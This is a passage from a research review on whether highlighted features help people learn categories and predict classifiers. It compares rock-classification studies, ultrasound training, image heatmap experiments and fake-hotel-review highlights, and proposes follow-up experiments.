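McDaniel and Nosofsky, who had worked on the earlier study, later found with Meagher that highlighting did not always help people classify new rocks (Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky, 2022, *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning*). It clearly helped when the categories were easy to confuse and the named features reliably told them apart. According to Do and Thomas (2023), in *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, Meagher's team found no benefit with the original task and materials, and found one only after switching to pairs of similar-looking rocks, such as anthracite and obsidian.

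Meagher and colleagues also gave some people causal explanations of why the highlighted features occur. These explanations did not improve learning further, at least under the conditions tested.

Do and Thomas then used the same pairs to compare reliable features with unreliable ones. In three of the six pairs, one or two distinct features could at least partly separate the rocks. In the other three, people had to weigh several properties at once, and the descriptions did not identify the category. Descriptions helped people classify new rocks only for the three pairs with distinct features. The researchers could not assign features to rocks at random, so the two sets of pairs may have differed in other ways.

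Two more experiments used only the harder kind of pair. Descriptions still did not help, but people who had them predicted higher scores for themselves.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, a study of ultrasound images, reports that detailed annotated feedback did not help people learn. The researchers had expected a benefit because annotations had helped in earlier medical studies, where trainees looked for a single target, such as a lesion in a mammogram, or checked one place, such as the appendix. The ultrasound task required several cues from different parts of the image, and some of them varied by degree, such as the brightness of the lines around blood vessels. The researchers suggest that these differences, or cues that were not reliable enough, may explain the result. Fake hotel reviews pose a similar difficulty because the evidence is scattered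 through the text and few words are decisive on their own.

### Practice tests helped, highlights mostly did not

Kang and colleagues tested highlighting and recall practice together. Korean undergraduates studied six kinds of rock, with six photographs of each kind and four seconds per photograph. They then either took an interim test on those photographs, typing each rock's name and seeing the answer, or studied the photographs again. Next, everyone studied six more kinds of rock. The final test followed immediately and had 48 photographs without marks, half of them new. People chose from 12 names, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

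Within each of these two groups, half of the people saw highlights at some point. The timing changed from one experiment to the next:

- In experiment 1, highlights appeared throughout study and on the questions and answers of the interim test.
- In experiment 2, they appeared throughout study and on the interim test's answers, but not on its questions.
- In experiment 3, they appeared only after the first round of study, either on the interim test's answers or on the photographs people studied again.

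The table gives the percentage correct on the final test. Each pair of columns splits the same people or photographs in a different way.

| Experiment and rocks | Highlights | No highlights | Interim test | Studied again | Old photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first six | 66.5 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 62.8 |
| 1, second six | 61.8 | 74.1 | 71.4 | 64.4 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
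| 2, first six | 70.1 | 69.6 | 73.8 | 65.9 | 77.5 | 62.2 |
| 2, second six | 66.5 | 68.2 | 71.4 | 63.3 | 70.7 | 64.0 |
| 3, first six | 62.3 | 58.0 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 52.1 |
| 3, second six | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 56.1 | 49.1 |

The interim test helped in all three experiments, even with the second six rocks, which it had not covered. In experiment 3, which had 240 people, those who took the test got about 56% of the new photographs of these rocks right, compared with 42% for those who studied again instead. A test may help because it makes people expect another one and try harder, or because it shows them that their way of studying isn't working.

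Highlights significantly lowered scores in experiment 1. Kang and colleagues suggest that people who saw highlights on the interim test's questions expected them on the final test too, so they memorised the descriptions instead of looking closely at the rocks. Removing the highlights from those questions in experiment 2 seemed to fix the problem.

That explanation doesn't fit half of the participants. People who studied the photographs again never saw a highlighted question, yet in experiment 1 highlights hurt their performance about as much as that of the people who took the test. Their procedure was exactly the same in experiment 2, but highlights no longer hurt their performance. With only 25 people in each group, some of the change between the experiments was probably due to chance. The researchers also suggest that four seconds was too short to read the descriptions and look at the rock.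 That applies to both groups, but it predicts harm in experiment 2 as well.

Experiment 3 is more favourable to highlights than the researchers' summary, which reports no benefit. The second six rocks never had highlights, so only the first six could show a direct effect. For those six, the published averages imply that people who had seen highlights got 55.4% of the new photographs right, against 48.8% for people who had not. On the old photographs, the gap was only about two points. The 6.7-point gain on new photographs has a margin of error of about 5 points and is one of many comparisons that could be drawn from these data, so it is only a hint. But Miyatsu and colleagues also found their benefit on new rocks, with highlights held back until after a first look.

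Experiment 3 also offers some evidence that people in online studies take notes. Of its 299 participants, 24 admitted to taking notes, and the researchers excluded them.

### Five images were enough when the cue was snow

Highlights from attribution methods can also teach people to predict a classifier's outputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the image experiment that *Sparks of Explainability* later described. The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk for three tasks, each with its own classifier, and analysed data from about 30 people per group.

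In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Six groups saw heatmaps in training, each from a different attribution method. One group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps of what naturally draws the eye, which have nothing to do with the classifier. No heatmaps appeared on the test images, but people could look back at the training examples while they answered. The researchers allowed this because Hase and Bansal's students had found the examples hard to remember.

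The first classifier told huskies and wolves apart by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of by the animal. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that people could not easily tell apart by shape. The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes and was wrong on half of the images shown. The researchers also balanced right and wrong predictions in the husky task, so that knowing the animals would not help people.

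The table gives the percentage of the classifier's outputs that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

| Heatmaps in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
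| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

On the husky task, people clearly did better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad heatmaps than with none. The same was true of saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the leaf task. No method helped on the fox task. Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points is far larger than any gain in prediction from text highlights. After only five images, the Grad-CAM group already scored 77.6%, compared with 55.7% for people without heatmaps.

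Colin and colleagues conclude from the unrelated maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their results don't clearly support this, since the group with unrelated maps did slightly worse on two tasks and slightly better on the third.

To explain the failure with the foxes, the researchers first checked a standard measure of faithfulness: how far the classifier's score falls when the most important pixels are removed. Heatmaps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and perhaps less. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on one task, but complexity did not explain the failure with the foxes either. The researchers then found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A heatmap can show that the classifier used a fox's ears, but not whether it responded to their width or their shape.

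This account is reasonable, but there were only three tasks, and they differed in other ways too. The fox classifier's mistakes may have followed no rule simple enough for anyone to learn. The account also can't explain why people learned so little from the logistic regression highlights in the hotel-review experiment, even though those highlights showed exactly what the classifier used.

### Who chooses the features?

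Geology experts chose the rock features, while an algorithm chose the regions in the heatmaps. Both approaches worked in some cases and failed in others, so highlighting can work without a human choosing what to mark. None of these experiments compared the two approaches on the same examples, so they can only be compared across studies.

An expert describes features that hold across a category, whereas an attribution method picks whatever counted most in one example, even if it means little in the next. Do and Thomas varied this reliability within an experiment and found that it affected learning. For text, their result predicts that people will learn more if the highlights mark only words that indicate the same label in most reviews. For BERT, the imitation model's fixed weights already come close to this. The highlights that Fernandes and colleagues optimised for machine students might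 also work, since the method chose them for what they taught about other texts.

Leaving out words that mattered only in one review makes the highlights a less complete account of the classifier's prediction for that review. A designer has to decide whether the highlights should explain that prediction or teach readers how the classifier will judge later reviews.

### One cue or hundreds?

Someone who notices the snow knows nearly everything needed to predict the husky classifier. Someone who learns one word in a hotel-review classifier knows very little. A simple calculation shows how little. Suppose a classifier adds up many independent word weights, its scores follow a bell curve, and it labels half of the reviews fake. If a reader knows the words responsible for a share s of the variance in the scores and adds them up perfectly, the reader will match the classifier's label with probability

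P = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

| Share of the variance the reader knows | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

In a classifier with 100 equally important words, a reader who had perfectly memorised ten of them would score only 60%. Arora's groups scored between 53% and 61%, about what the same calculation predicts for people who know words that account for between 1% and 11% of the variance. The match doesn't prove that they knew this much, but it shows that people could learn something real and still guess at close to chance. Such partial knowledge also fits the cue-word group's success at editing, because knowing a few strong words is enough for that task.

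None of these experiments varied only the number of cues, so the husky, rock and ultrasound tasks can be compared only across studies. The effect of the number of cues would be easy to test with text. Researchers could fit one logistic regression model limited to ten words and another with hundreds, then show people the same reviews with highlights from each. If the number of cues is the main obstacle, seeing twenty highlighted reviews should help people predict the ten-word model's outputs, even if it doesn't help them predict the larger model's.

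### A mark, a description or both?

The circles that helped people learn rock categories were paired with descriptions. Each circle showed where to look, and the description named a feature of the whole category. Captions with descriptions but no circles failed in the first experiment by Miyatsu and colleagues. Ordinary text highlights show where to look but don't describe a category feature.

The hotel-review results only partly fit this pattern. The group given the cue-word list saw general patterns alongside marked examples, and kept most of its editing gain. But Lai and colleagues' six guidelines improved accuracy without any marks. Written rules may be enough for reviews because readers can easily spot a mention of a husband or a bathroom, whereas "crystalline material" is hard to recognise unless someone points it out.

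If the rock results carry over to text, a short label on each mark should help most when the pattern is hard to spot. The screen could colour "my" and "family" and also label both words "mentions companions". The reader could then apply the pattern to "husband" in the next review, provided that the classifier treats these words alike. Neither Miyatsu and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues tested circles without descriptions, so a study comparing marks and labels would need groups with marks only, labels only and both, plus a control.

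### Do reasons help?

Meagher and colleagues varied causal explanations within their study and found no added benefit. This seems to conflict with Qu, Guo and Wang's finding that broader patterns helped people spot fake reviews.

Explaining what causes a rock's veins gives the learner no new way to recognise marble, because the veins are already named. By contrast, a pattern such as "fake reviews name prominent places" covers words the learner has never seen highlighted, including the names of other cities. So a note that extends a highlighted word to similar words should help more than one that only explains why the word is there. An explanation might still make an odd word easier to remember. The rock result is weak evidence against this, because veins in marble are easy to remember without an explanation.

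### Practice and looking back

Interim tests are the best-supported addition, because Kang and colleagues varied them at random in three experiments and they helped each time. But they helped people with and without highlights by similar amounts. If the same holds for text, recall practice should raise everyone's scores without increasing the learning effect.

Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the weak results with the hotel reviews either, since people guessed the label before seeing each set of highlights. But they didn't practise recalling the words behind it. No experiment described here has asked readers to mark the words they think the classifier used before showing them the real highlights, which would match the aim of highlighting more closely.

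People saw each photograph 25 times in the rock study with the clearest success, compared with at most twice in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. This again compares separate studies, so repetition may not explain the difference. In the hotel-review tutorials, spaced repetition did not beat random examples, but a word had to appear only twice to count as repeated. A stronger version would repeat the same twenty words across many different reviews, so that people practised the cues instead of memorising particular texts.

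The option to look back may have mattered more in the image experiment than the heatmaps' design suggests, because people had to apply what the marks showed but not remember it. Colin and colleagues gave every group this option, so they couldn't measure how much it contributed. The fox task failed even when people could look back, so forgetting was not the only obstacle there. In a text experiment, the control group would also need to be able to look back at its own unmarked reviews, and half of each group should have to answer from memory.
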